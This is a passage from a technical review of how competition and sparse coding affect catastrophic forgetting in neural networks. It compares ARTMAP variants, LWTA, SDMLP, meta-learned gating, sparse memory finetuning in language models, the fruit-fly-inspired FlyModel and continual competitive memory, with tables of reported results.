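Parrado-Hernández and colleagues tested it more widely in 2003, averaging over 100 training sets for each problem. They also pruned fuzzy ARTMAP after training, repeatedly removing the category whose loss least reduced accuracy on the training data, until it was about as small as distributed ARTMAP. Each cell below gives the number of categories and the accuracy on new points.

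| Problem | Fuzzy ARTMAP | Distributed ARTMAP | Pruned fuzzy ARTMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle covering 50% of the square | 23; 93.7% | 12; 88.9% | 12; 89.8% |
| Circle covering 30% | 18; 94.9% | 7; 75.8% | 7; 84.1% |
| Four circles | 53; 88.2% | 33; 87.2% | 33; 88.2% |
| Four squares | 32; 96.2% | 31; 95.7% | 30; 95.4% |
| Concentric rings | 125; 84.6% | 125; 80.9% | 125; 84.6% |
| Four circles, noisy | 146; 76.5% | 85; 81.1% | 85; 81.6% |
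| Four squares, noisy | 176; 72.8% | 111; 80.4% | 110; 78.5% |

Distributed ARTMAP did best on noisy data, where it was both smaller and more accurate than fuzzy ARTMAP. Without noise, the benefit depended on the shape of the classes. Distributed coding didn't make the network smaller on squares, because boxes already fit them. On the rings, the categories nearest to an input often belonged to neighbouring rings and added weight to the wrong label, so the network kept switching back to a single winner.

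Pruning did about as well as distributed coding on the noisy problems, and removing categories made fuzzy ARTMAP more accurate. Many of the extra categories had evidently stored only noise. Most of the benefit in these tests may therefore come from having fewer categories, regardless of how the network reduces their number. But pruning needs the training data afterwards, so it can't be used when old data are gone, while distributed ARTMAP can learn from each example as it arrives.

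### When the vote goes wrong

Distributed ARTMAP did worst on the smaller circle, scoring 75.8% when always answering "outside" would have scored 70%. Instance counting caused this, because categories outside the circle had learned more examples and so had more weight in the vote, even for points inside it. On a problem with two circles that together contained 25% of the points, accuracy was 78.9%. It rose to 95.2%, slightly above fuzzy ARTMAP, when Parrado-Hernández and colleagues drew half of the points from the same two circles.

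Instance counting would also be a weakness in sequential training, because it can change an old answer without changing any threshold. Suppose an item from an old task gives an activity of 0.7 to its own category, which has learned 100 examples, and 0.3 to a category with a different label, which has learned 50. The votes are 70 and 15, so the network answers correctly. If the second category then learns 950 more examples from a new task, its vote rises to 300 and the network gives the wrong answer.

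Letting only nearby categories vote may avoid much of this. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues added distributed learning to FasArt, a relative of fuzzy ARTMAP whose categories respond most strongly at their centres and not at all to distant inputs. On the smaller circle, their version scored 96.3% with 12 categories, while ordinary FasArt scored 97.0% with 56. Part of this reduction in categories came from another change they made, to how FasArt builds its categories. Still, the comparison suggests that a few nearby units make a better code than all of them, which is close to what French wanted from semi-distributed codes.

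### Simpler remedies

Carpenter had already developed ways to gain some benefits of distributed codes without changing how the network learns. ART-EMAP trains with a single winner but lets several categories contribute to each prediction during testing. This improves accuracy, especially when training examples are few, because one badly placed category no longer determines the prediction alone. ARTMAP-IC adds instance counting and a modified search that handles identical inputs with different labels better. Voting among several ARTMAP networks also averages out some errors, but it multiplies the memory required by the number of networks.

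Carpenter concedes that none of these prevents noise from creating categories during training unless learning is also slow. But a network that learns slowly cannot learn a rare case from a single example, which was one of the main reasons to use ART.

### Has anyone tested the threshold rule at scale?

Parrado-Hernández and colleagues used two input features in all their tests. Distributed ARTMAP did poorly on their most demanding problem, the curved surface. With clean data, it reduced the number of categories by only 3%, from 1,351 to 1,309, while the average error rose from 0.015 to 0.064. Similar heights occur at many separate places on such a surface, so the members of each output class are scattered and a group of categories can seldom share them.

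*ART Neural Networks for Medical Data Analysis and Fast Distributed Learning* (Carpenter and Milenova, 2000) describes a much larger problem, predicting which emergency patients needed hospital treatment for a heart condition. The database had 3,068 patients with 309 variables each. Only 15.7% of the patients needed this treatment, which made instance counting counterproductive, as it was on the smaller circle. The final system combined features from several versions of ARTMAP and compared well with logistic regression and decision trees. The paper also discusses distributed ART but doesn't report using it for this task.

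The threshold rule has some support from biology. Henry Markram and Misha Tsodyks reported in 1996 that training a connection between two neurons strengthened its response to isolated test pulses, but not to pulses at 23 per second. Carpenter notes that their data show weaker responses at 30 and 40 per second. A larger multiplicative weight would strengthen all of these responses. In distributed ART, raising a threshold does both things, because the signal to a category unit has one part that depends on the input and another that depends only on the threshold. For a fully active unit, one version of the signal is

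$$\min(I,\; 1-\tau) + 0.8\,\tau$$

Raising $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the response to a weak input of 0.3 from 0.46 to 0.78, but reduces the response to an input of 1 from 0.96 to 0.88. *Redistribution of Synaptic Efficacy Supports Stable Pattern Learning in Neural Networks* compares this pattern with the recordings and finds a close resemblance. This is evidence that real synapses may work somewhat like thresholds, but the comparison does not test how long a network remembers.

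The case for retention still rests on Carpenter's mathematics. All the classification tests drew their training points at random from the whole problem, so no class was absent while the network learned another. No published experiment seems to have trained two networks on a sequence of tasks, with the product rule in one network, the threshold rule in the other, and everything else identical. Such an experiment could be small, like Carpenter and Grossberg's test of ART 1 with and without matching, and it would show whether protecting the weights also preserves the network's answers.

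## Does competition inside a backpropagation-trained network reduce forgetting?

Researchers have not yet tested distributed ART on sequential learning, but they have run many such tests on MLPs with competing hidden units. In these networks, backpropagation still sets the weights, and competition only determines which hidden units respond to an input. Competition reduced forgetting in some tests, usually when combined with other changes to the network, and increased it in others.

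### Local winner-take-all blocks

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (*Compete to Compute*, 2013) divided each hidden layer into blocks of two units that compete by a *local winner-take-all* (LWTA) rule. In each block, the unit with the larger total input outputs that total, and the other outputs zero. For example, blocks with total inputs of (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.3, −0.1) output (0.8, 0) and (0, −0.1).

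A small change in the total input to a unit that loses the competition does not affect the output, so the unit's slope is zero and no error signal travels back through it. Its outgoing weights don't change either, because their updates are proportional to its output, which is zero. A training step on a new item B therefore changes only the weights of the units that won for B.

With blocks of two, half of an LWTA layer is always active, so its codes are much less sparse than French had in mind. A ReLU layer with random summed inputs also has about half its units active, so two unrelated inputs share about as many active units in either layer. LWTA still has a small advantage because winners can have negative outputs, so some terms cancel in the dot product of the two activation patterns. If the summed inputs are independent and normally distributed around zero, correcting a linear readout's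 answer for a new item B changes its answer for an old item A by about 16% of that correction with LWTA and 32% with ReLU.

Srivastava and colleagues tested retention on MNIST using networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each network learned the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, and was then tested on 0 to 4 again. The figures are averages over ten starting points, and guessing would give an error of 80%.

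| Hidden units | Error on 0–4 after learning them | Error on 0–4 after learning 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| LWTA | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| ReLU | 1.3% | 16.6% |
| Sigmoid | 1.4% | 57.8% |

The biggest difference was between the sigmoid network and the other two. LWTA's advantage over ReLU varied from run to run, and with other learning rates its error was usually about half of ReLU's rather than a third.

The test was also lenient because it measured only the damage to the hidden layers. Srivastava and colleagues saved the output weights after the first task, started the second task with new ones, and restored the old ones for the final test, which is the task-incremental setting. They also used only one pair of tasks, and they trained all three networks with the same learning rate and momentum, which may have suited some activation functions better than others.

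### Did the advantage hold?

Later that year, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) ran a broader comparison in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. They tested sigmoid, ReLU, LWTA and maxout, a relative of LWTA in which all the units in a block share one set of outgoing weights. They trained each network with and without *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of units for each training example. They used three pairs of tasks: a task and the same task with its inputs rearranged, two similar tasks, and two dissimilar ones. For each combination, they tried 25 random settings of the learning rate and other options so that no result depended on a single choice.

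Goodfellow and colleagues found that the advantage of local winner-take-all (LWTA) did not hold across tasks, and they rejected the idea that it is generally resistant to forgetting. The ranking of the activation functions changed from one pair of tasks to the next. On the similar tasks, LWTA without dropout was the worst of the eight combinations of activation function and training with or without dropout. Dropout helped much more reliably than any activation function.

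Dropout's success in reducing forgetting complicates the case for competition, because dropout picks units at random. *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning* (2020) reports that networks trained with dropout behave as if they had gates, with separate pathways for different tasks that persist as training continues. If so, dropout produces some of the separation that competition is supposed to impose.

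ReLU networks may also separate inputs well enough that making their units compete in pairs adds little. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) treat ReLU as competition against a fixed value of zero. They recorded which units in a trained ReLU layer were on for each MNIST test image, then classified the image using only these on–off patterns, by finding the most similar ones. This method made 158 errors in 10,000 images, compared with 161 for the network itself, so images of the same digit evidently activated similar sets of units. The sets also settled quickly. Early in training, a typical unit switched on or off for about 20% of images between passes, but this soon fell below 5%. However, those images came in mixed order, and switching tasks could disrupt the sets again.

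### A fixed, sparse second layer

The *fixed expansion layer* (FEL), which Coop, Mishtal and Arel proposed in 2013, imposes much stronger sparsity. It is a large second hidden layer with sparse, fixed connections, some excitatory and some inhibitory. Only a few of its units respond to each input. The error signal passes back through those units alone, so it reaches only part of the first hidden layer.

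Kemker and colleagues compared a FEL network with an ordinary MLP of roughly similar size. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on everything it had learned so far by the accuracy of an MLP trained on all the data at once, then averaging over the sequence. A score of 1 would mean no loss. In one experiment, the networks learned half the classes together and the rest one at a time. In the other, the researchers rearranged the input features for each session, as in permuted MNIST.

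| Dataset | New classes: MLP | New classes: FEL | Rearranged inputs: MLP | Rearranged inputs: FEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Bird photographs | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Sound recordings | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

FEL helped on every dataset when new classes arrived one at a time, while EWC did about as badly as the plain MLP. On rearranged inputs, FEL did worse than the MLP on every dataset. It also scored lower than the MLP, 0.45 against 0.60 on average, when the networks learned photographs and then sounds, or the reverse.

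A likely reason for the split is that training on one class pushes down the outputs for all the others. In an MLP this affects nearly every input, while in FEL it mainly affects inputs that share active units with the new class. Rearranged inputs don't cause this problem because every session includes all the classes, so FEL gives up capacity and flexibility there for protection it doesn't need. Kemker and colleagues found that enlarging FEL could improve it a great deal, but this required 40 times as much memory.

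### How the SDMLP works

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, adapted Kanerva's memory design, in which each pattern is written to a few fixed locations, into an MLP that learns its locations by backpropagation. They call it the SDMLP. It has one hidden layer, and each training step works as follows:

1. Scale the input so that its length, as a vector, is 1.
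2. Take the dot product of the input with each hidden unit's weights. These weights also have length 1 and cannot be negative, and the units have no bias, so the result depends only on how similar the weights are to the input.
3. Find the activation ranked $k+1$, subtract it from every activation, and set any negative results to zero. This leaves the $k$ strongest units active.
4. Calculate the outputs from those units, again without a bias.
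5. Backpropagate the error, set any negative weights to zero, and rescale each hidden unit's weights to length 1.

Suppose four units have activations of (0.9, 0.51, 0.5, 0.3) and $k$ is 2. Subtracting the third-largest value and setting negative results to zero gives (0.4, 0.01, 0, 0). Keeping the two largest activations unchanged and setting the rest to zero would instead give (0.9, 0.51, 0, 0). The second unit's activation is only slightly above the third's, so with subtraction its outgoing weights barely change, whereas without it they would change more than half as much as the first unit's.

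The scaling in steps 2 and 5 stops a few units from winning every input just because their weights are large. The network can develop dead units, as in plain competitive learning. It then has fewer units to learn a new task with, so it overwrites more of what it learned on old tasks.

Bricken and colleagues deal with dead units by gradually reducing $k$. All the units start active and move toward the data before competition makes them specialise. For example, $k$ might fall linearly from 1,000 to 10 over 100 passes through the data. They take the idea from biology, where cells that inhibit their neighbours in the adult brain can excite them early in development.

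### Results on new classes

Their main test was class-incremental Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of photograph into five pairs. A separate frozen network, pretrained on ImageNet, converted each image into 256 numbers. The SDMLP's hidden layer also trained on ImageNet first, while $k$ shrank. The SDMLP then trained on each pair for 2,000 passes, a number Bricken and colleagues chose to encourage forgetting.

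| Method | Accuracy, 1,000 hidden units | Accuracy, 10,000 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | – | 21% |
| ReLU with dropout | 21% | – |
| Top-$k$ selection alone, $k=10$ | 29% | – |
| EWC | 67% | 65% |
| SDMLP, $k=10$ | 63% | 71% |
| SDMLP, $k=1$ | 70% | – |
| SDMLP with EWC | 83% | 86% |
| Training on all classes at once | 93% | 93% |

The ReLU network forgot essentially everything except the last two classes, and dropout did not help. The SDMLP retained most of what it had learned without stored examples or a signal that the task had changed.

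The competitive network's lead over elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is small, partly because Bricken and colleagues improved EWC's performance for the comparison. EWC originally scored about 20% on split MNIST because the network became so confident on each task that its error gradient vanished, and EWC uses that gradient to measure which weights matter. Making the network less confident during this measurement raised the score to 63%. Combining the two methods worked far better than using either alone. Competition limits which units change, while EWC limits how far the important weights of those units can move. However, EWC requires information about where each task ends.

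Wider layers helped on this test, as the overlap calculation predicts. Two random codes with 10 active units share 0.1 units on average in a layer of 1,000 and 0.01 in a layer of 10,000. On split MNIST, however, width made no difference to the SDMLP with $k=10$, which scored 53% at both sizes. With $k=1$ and 1,000 units it scored 69%. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes in 50 pairs, it scored higher with $k=10$ (39%) than with $k=1$ (32%). The best degree of sparsity thus depends on the data, as French found with sharpening.

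### Which parts matter?

Top-$k$ selection alone scored 29%, so most of the improvement came from the other parts of the design. Bricken and colleagues removed or altered these parts one at a time in a network with 1,000 hidden units and $k=10$.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Allow negative weights | 57% |
| Add momentum to gradient descent | 54% |
| Silence the losers without subtracting from the winners | 38% |
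| Use the final value of $k$ from the start | 35% |
| Train with Adam | 23% |
| Train with RMSProp | 20% |
| Stop rescaling the hidden weights | 20% |
| Add a bias to the hidden units | 20% |
| Add a bias to the output units | 20% |

Several small changes were each enough to undo nearly all the benefit. One of them, adding an output bias, has little to do with competition between hidden units. With the bias, the network learned to favour whichever classes it was currently being trained on. Removing the bias made no difference to the other methods, which had worse problems.

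The optimiser matters because many optimisers use past gradients as well as the current one. Momentum, for example, updates each weight at every step using a running average of its gradients. The weights of a unit that has stopped winning therefore keep changing for a while, in a direction that may be out of date, which weakens the protection that losing units normally have.

RMSProp causes trouble when a unit starts winning again. It divides each gradient $g$ by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. After a long silence that average is close to zero, and with the usual setting the new gradient raises it to only $0.01g^2$. The step is then

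$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{0.01\,g^2}} = 10$$

times the learning rate for any positive gradient, however small. For a gradient of 0.2, this is 50 times the step that plain gradient descent would take. Adam, which combines both kinds of average, took a step about five times too large in the same situation and also kept moving silent units. When Bricken and colleagues trained directly on image pixels, Adam and RMSProp kept killing off units after competition began. Ashley and colleagues had found RMSProp the best of four optimisers for retention in small ordinary networks, so an optimiser's record on one kind of network may not carry over to another.

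The units of the full SDMLP were also more specialised. Bricken and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each unit's activity was spread over the ten classes. Entropy is 0 for a unit that responds to one class and 2.30 for one that responds equally to all ten. The average, weighted by how often each unit was active, was 0.99 for the SDMLP, 1.48 for top-$k$ selection alone and 2.25 for ReLU. Without rescaling, 13 "greedy" units with very large weights won across many classes, and the average was 1.96. This supports the explanation that the SDMLP retains more because different classes use different units.

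### How much depends on the prepared inputs?

The SDMLP did not depend entirely on pretraining. Without ImageNet training for its hidden layer, the network with 10,000 units scored 77%, slightly better than before, although the one with 1,000 units and $k=1$ fell from 70% to 56%. On raw pixels, still with ImageNet training, the larger network scored 42%, while the same kind of network reached only 53% when it trained on all ten classes together. EWC scored 19% on pixels, though Bricken and colleagues had not retuned it for that input.

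In all these tests, the competing layer received fixed inputs, either pixels or the outputs of a frozen network. When Bricken and colleagues trained the competing layer together with the layers below it, many units died and the network failed to retain earlier tasks. They suspect the lower layers kept changing the inputs before the competing units could settle. This is a serious limit, since most modern networks learn all their layers together.

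Strong competition also reduced accuracy on ordinary, mixed data. On CIFAR-10, an image network ending in an SDMLP layer matched the accuracy of one ending in a ReLU layer only when at least 250 units could be active. On ImageNet, even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were too few to match it.

*Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) reported a similar loss of accuracy in a k-WTA network trained without backpropagation. Raising the share of active units from 5% to 25% increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 features from 38.3% to 46.4% with mixed training and from 40.9% to 42.9% with sequential training. Forgetting also fell slightly, so greater sparsity lowered accuracy without reducing forgetting. On MNIST, sequential accuracy hardly changed between 10% and 25% active units.

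### A less sparse network that forgot less

Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to Continually Learn* that designers should optimise directly for retention instead of optimising for sparsity and hoping retention follows. Their method, ANML, uses *meta-learning*, in which an outer round of training adjusts a network so that it learns better in an inner round.

ANML has two networks. One classifies images. The other, the gating network, takes the same image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each unit in one layer of the classifier. Multiplying the units' activations by these numbers weakens or turns off some units, which also reduces how much their outgoing weights can change. In each round, the classifier takes 20 training steps on a single kind of handwritten character. The program then measures the classifier's errors on that character and on 64 images drawn from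 all the training characters, and backpropagates those errors through the 20 steps to improve the gating network and the classifier's starting weights.

After 20,000 such rounds, Beaulieu and colleagues froze everything except the classifier's last layer and trained that layer on 600 new characters, one after another, with 15 images of each. They compared ANML with OML, an earlier meta-learning method without a gating network. Both methods produced sparse codes, although neither rewarded sparsity.

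| Method | Active units | Accuracy on new images after 600 characters | Relative loss compared with mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OML | 3.9% | 18.2% | 70% |
| OML, training only the last layer | 3.9% | 44.2% | 27% |
| ANML | 5.9% | 63.8% | 10% |

ANML forgot least even though its code was less sparse than OML's. About 53% of its units were active before gating, so the gates produced most of the sparsity. Every unit still responded to at least one character, so the gates created no dead units.

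The comparison doesn't show that extra activity helps, because the two methods also differ in architecture and in how many weights they train. But the two versions of OML have the same sparse features and still differ by 26 points, depending on how much of the network keeps learning. The share of active units therefore predicts forgetting poorly. Which units are active for which inputs matters more, as French's voting data had already suggested. ANML was also trained on 963 similar characters before the test, an advantage few continual learners have.

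### Gates that know the task

A designer can also use a cue that identifies the task to switch units on, instead of letting them compete. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) describes a method of this kind by Masse, Grant and Freedman, in which the cue selects a sparse group of units that only partly overlaps with the groups for other tasks. If each cue switches on a random 20% of a layer, two tasks share 4% of the layer on average. Tasks with very similar inputs therefore use mostly different units, which ordinary competition cannot guarantee.

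*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compared eight methods on split MNIST and found that those using a context signal had zero forgetting, while those without one forgot substantially. The paper also argues that without such a signal, forgetting is maximal regardless of the learning algorithm. That claim is too strong, because in tests by Bricken and colleagues that gave no cue at test time, a ReLU network scored 21% on split MNIST, while EWC scored 61% and the SDMLP 69%.

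A method that relies on task cues may also fail without them. Active Dendrites, a network that combines k-WTA with context gating, was designed for permuted MNIST with known tasks. When Bricken and colleagues ran it on class-incremental split MNIST, it scored 20%, about the same as the ReLU network.

A *mixture of experts*, a design used in many large language models, learns which subnetworks to use for each piece of the input, so it needs no outside cue. A small network called a router sends each piece to a few of the many subnetworks, or experts. The experts compete as whole blocks, and those that lose are not updated.

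*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (2024) proves, for a simplified model, that experts come to specialise in different tasks and that the router learns to pick the right expert for each task. But the system converges only if the router stops learning after enough rounds of training. Otherwise the router could send an old task to a different expert even if the expert that learned it had not changed, much as an old input can move to another category in fuzzy ART. Adding experts may not help, because the router then takes longer to converge.

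Experts also limit forgetting only in the part of a network that contains them. In a transformer, the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, usually process every input with the same weights. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) identifies these layers as a source of forgetting in models with sparse experts.

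### Updating a few memory slots in a language model

Some language models now include a *memory layer*, which is close to a very large hidden layer with k-WTA competition. Each slot has a key, which is like a unit's incoming weights, and a value, which is like its outgoing weights. For each word or part of a word, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the current activity and adds up their values, counting better matches more heavily.

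Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, put a memory layer with a million slots into a 1.3-billion-parameter model. For each token, the model reads 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. The researchers then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using many paraphrases of each, and tested whether it could still answer other questions.

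Competition for reading turned out not to be enough. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that a batch had read, the model still forgot. Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and nearly every text reads them. So they updated only slots that the new material used unusually often, ranking each slot $i$ by

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of times the current batch reads the slot, $N$ is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and $n_i$ is how many of those batches read the slot. Search engines have long used this formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

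Suppose a batch makes 1,000 reads and the sample has 1,000 batches. If the batch reads a slot 50 times, but 900 of the sample batches also read it, the slot scores 0.005. If the batch reads a slot 20 times, but just 9 sample batches read it, the slot scores 0.092 and ranks higher. Lin and colleagues updated the 500 top-ranked slots and froze the rest of the model. If those slots were chosen at random, the updates for two facts would share 0.25 slots on average.

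Learning the facts lowered the model's score on general questions by 11%. Updating all the weights of an ordinary model lowered the score by 89%, and LoRA, which trains small additions to many layers, lowered it by 71%. Choosing the same number of slots by read count alone taught the model about as much as choosing them by TF-IDF but caused more forgetting, so TF-IDF's comparison with general text helped limit forgetting.

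The memory model used plain gradient descent, which reduced its forgetting further, while the other two methods used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Sparse updating still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW, so the choice of optimiser did not create its advantage. With plain gradient descent, full updating still forgot heavily. At the setting where it learned best, it scored 0.65 on the new facts, below the memory model's score of over 0.7, and its score on general questions fell from about 0.14 to 0.01.

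This is the largest-scale evidence in favour of selective updates, but it does not test competition alone, because the method uses counts from general text to choose which slots to leave unchanged, much as EWC uses importance estimates. The tasks also only involved learning facts, which a model could instead look up in a document.

Two smaller studies by another group added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared TF-IDF with a rule based on how much a slot's share of reads differs from its usual share. TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the model learned one set of questions, but the new rule worked better on another set.

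In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the model on medical exam questions, then tested it on trivia and measured its perplexity on encyclopedia text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. The sparse results below all use the newer rule for choosing slots.

| Method | Medical questions | Trivia | Perplexity |
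|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory, added to existing layers | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| The same, with adjustable memory strength | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory, replacing existing layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Updating all weights | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

With added memory, the model forgot very little, but it also learned about half as much as with LoRA. It gained 2.5 points on medical questions and lost 0.4 on trivia, while with LoRA it gained 4.6 and lost 6.3. When the model could adjust the strength of the memory, it gained 3.4 points and lost 3.3. The low forgetting may therefore come partly from learning less, which was not the case in the larger experiment by Lin and colleagues.

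Replacing existing layers did badly because it discarded the knowledge stored in them, and sparse updates could not restore it. The new memory layers were also trained on general conversations before any medical questions. This earlier training may explain why the model with added memory predicted text slightly better than the original, but Gupta and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of updating only a few slots.

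## Can networks that avoid end-to-end backpropagation retain more?

The networks in the previous section still learned by backpropagation, and the SDMLP lost its protection against forgetting when the layers below it were also learning. Several other systems combine competition with learning rules that don't send errors back through multiple layers. They mostly avoid this problem by not learning features. Some receive features from a frozen network or from fixed random connections, and others compare raw pixels with stored prototypes.

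### A circuit from the fruit fly

A fruit fly learns which smells to approach or avoid with a circuit of two main layers. About 50 types of neuron carry signals about the smell to some 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from about six of these types, chosen more or less at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of the Kenyon cells. Those still active signal to output neurons that drive behaviours such as approach. If a shock accompanies the smell, the fly weakens only the connections from the active Kenyon cells to the "approach" neuron.

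Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, turned this circuit into a classifier called the FlyModel. It handles each training example in three steps:

1. Pass the input through fixed random connections to a layer about 40 times wider.
2. Keep the strongest few activations, set the rest to zero and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.
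3. Strengthen the weights from the active units to the correct class, and leave every other weight alone.

If $\phi_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $\beta$ is the learning rate, the third step is

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow \min(1,\; w_{ij} + \beta\,\phi_i) \quad \text{for the correct class } j \text{ only}$$

Every change is an addition, so training on the same examples in any order produces the same final weights. A previously correct answer can become wrong only when a newer class outscores the correct one.

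The main test, MNIST-20, combined the ten digits with the ten types of clothing in Fashion-MNIST and presented them as ten pairs of classes. Training used each image once, and all the images of one class before any of the next. A frozen network, pretrained on Japanese characters, converted each image into 84 features. The other methods used the same features. They included gradient episodic memory (GEM), which uses stored examples to check whether an update would harm old tasks, and brain-inspired replay, which generates imitations of old activity. The memory loss in the table is the accuracy on a task just after learning it minus the accuracy at the end of training, averaged over tasks.

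| Method | Accuracy after 10 classes | Memory loss after 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| FlyModel | 86% | 7 points |
| Brain-inspired replay | 77% | 42 points |
| GEM | 69% | 24 points |
| EWC | 58% | 27 points |
| Ordinary MLP | 19% | Nearly 100 points |

After all 20 classes, the FlyModel scored 75%, at least 19 points better than any other sequential method and 11 points worse than an MLP trained on all the classes together. Order doesn't affect the FlyModel's weights, so the 11-point gap comes from its simple design rather than from sequential training. The FlyModel was also less accurate than the ordinary MLP on a task it had just learned. It scored about 82% (its final accuracy plus its memory loss), whereas the MLP must have scored close to 100%, because its memory loss was nearly total.

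The FlyModel scored 41% on CIFAR-100, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. This was at least 15 points higher than the other sequential methods and 13 points lower than mixed training.

Accuracy depended on both parts of the design. Without the competition step, accuracy on MNIST-20 fell to about 7%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. When Shen and colleagues kept the sparse code but trained the output weights by logistic regression, which also lowers the scores of wrong classes, accuracy fell from 75% to 54%.

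Lowering the score of a wrongly predicted class can make a network forget earlier inputs. Suppose input A activates units 1, 2 and 3 and belongs to class X, while input B activates units 2, 3 and 4 and belongs to class Y. Each update changes a weight by 0.1. Under the fly's rule, A ends up with a score of 0.3 for X and 0.2 for Y, so the network still classifies it correctly. The classic perceptron rule also subtracts from the wrongly predicted class after a mistake. When B arrives, the network predicts X, so the rule cuts X's weights from units 2 and 3 back to zero. A then scores 0.1 for X and 0.2 for Y, so the network now assigns it to the wrong class.

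Shen and colleagues also estimated how much the codes for similar inputs overlap. The earlier $k/n$ calculation assumed random codes, so it does not cover this case. Let $a$ be the share of active units and $s$ the cosine similarity of two inputs, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For one common kind of random expansion, the two inputs' codes share roughly $a^{1-s}$ of their active units.

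| Similarity of inputs | Shared units, 5% active | Shared units, 1% active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 63% |

Competition separates moderately different inputs well, but near-duplicates much less well. The quality of the incoming features therefore matters, and the FlyModel cannot improve them.

The model also depends on balanced data. Its weights are running totals, so a class with twice as many training images would get roughly twice the score. The full rule includes a decay term that would turn the totals into averages, but would also shrink the weights for old classes while new ones train. Shen and colleagues set the decay term to zero, which works on their datasets because the classes have equal or roughly equal numbers of images.

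### Setting old memories aside

Another way to protect old prototypes is to take them out of the competition when the data change. The memory that Ororbia (2021) describes in *Continual Competitive Memory* (CCM) consists of blocks of prototypes, and only the current block can learn. The network scales each image to length 1 and compares it with the prototypes in that block. If the best match exceeds a threshold, much like ART's vigilance, the winner $w$ moves toward the image $x$ and returns to length 1:

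$$w \leftarrow \frac{w + \upsilon\,(x - w)}{\lVert w + \upsilon\,(x - w)\rVert}$$

Each prototype has its own learning rate $\upsilon$, which shrinks slightly each time the prototype wins. If nothing matches, an alarm counter goes up and the network checks its older blocks. An older block that matches often enough becomes current again. If the counter passes its limit first, the network starts a new block. Each prototype also counts the labels of the images it wins and predicts the most common label.

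Ororbia tested CCM on raw pixels from split MNIST and from NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in varied typefaces. Each image appeared once. The competitive models had at most 125 prototypes, and the MLP had about the same number of weights. The "just learned" figures below are calculated from the reported final accuracy and average change on old tasks.

| Method | MNIST, just learned | MNIST, after all tasks | NotMNIST, just learned | NotMNIST, after all tasks |
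|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 98.7% | 61.3% | 97.3% | 62.2% |
| Plain competitive learning | 89.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% | 83.9% |
| ART-C 2A | 86.8% | 72.2% | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| CCM | 95.9% | 94.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| CCM with an MLP | 98.6% | 98.5% | 95.7% | 95.5% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between competitive learners and an MLP on the same sequence, and every competitive learner retained more than the MLP. But the MLP did better than all the purely competitive models on tasks it had just learned, beating CCM by nearly nine points on NotMNIST.

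Ororbia calls the test class-incremental, but every task used the same two output labels, so no model had to choose among ten digits and guessing scores 50%. The MLP's 61% on MNIST works out to about 52% on the four older pairs of digits, so it had forgotten almost everything about them.

ART-C 2A did worse than plain competitive learning, but this may not hold for fuzzy ART, which guarantees that a category keeps its old members. ART-C 2A lacks that guarantee because it moves its templates toward new inputs and merges the two most similar ones whenever it exceeds its limit of 125.

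The combined system uses CCM to choose which of the MLP's hidden units to switch on, but the MLP still learns by backpropagation. At test time, the system assigns a pool of images to a block by majority vote. If all the images in the pool come from one task, the majority can be right even when many individual images match the wrong block. The 98.5% is therefore closer to a task-incremental result, whereas the plain MLP was tested without this pooling.

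CCM can add blocks without limit. Its thresholds are fixed, so a gradual change in the data might never cross them, and the current prototypes would then drift as they do in ordinary competitive learning.

### Maps with units that settle

In a self-organizing map, a winner's neighbours also learn, which spreads the damage from new inputs. Vaidya, Mali and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-mimetic Task-free Unsupervised Online Learning with Continual Self-Organizing Maps*, found substantial forgetting in plain maps on every dataset they tried. Their remedy, the continual SOM (CSOM), gives each unit its own learning rate and neighbourhood radius, along with a running estimate of how much its inputs vary. (Maps can also serve as routers. Bashivan, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning with Self-Organizing Maps*, use one to allocate parts of a standard supervised network to different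 kinds of input.)

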